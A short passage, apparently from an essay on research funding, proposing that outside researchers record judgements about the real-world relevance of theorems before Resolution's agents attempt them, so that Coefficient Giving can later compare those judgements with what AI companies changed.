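Existing grant records do not separate automated research from the rest, so they cannot show which effect is stronger. Resolution's grant offers a chance to find out. Before Resolution's agents try to prove a theorem, outside researchers could record how well they think the theorem's assumptions fit real AI training and what a company should do differently if the theorem is true. A few years later, Coefficient Giving could compare those judgements with what companies changed, and count the theorems that nobody used.
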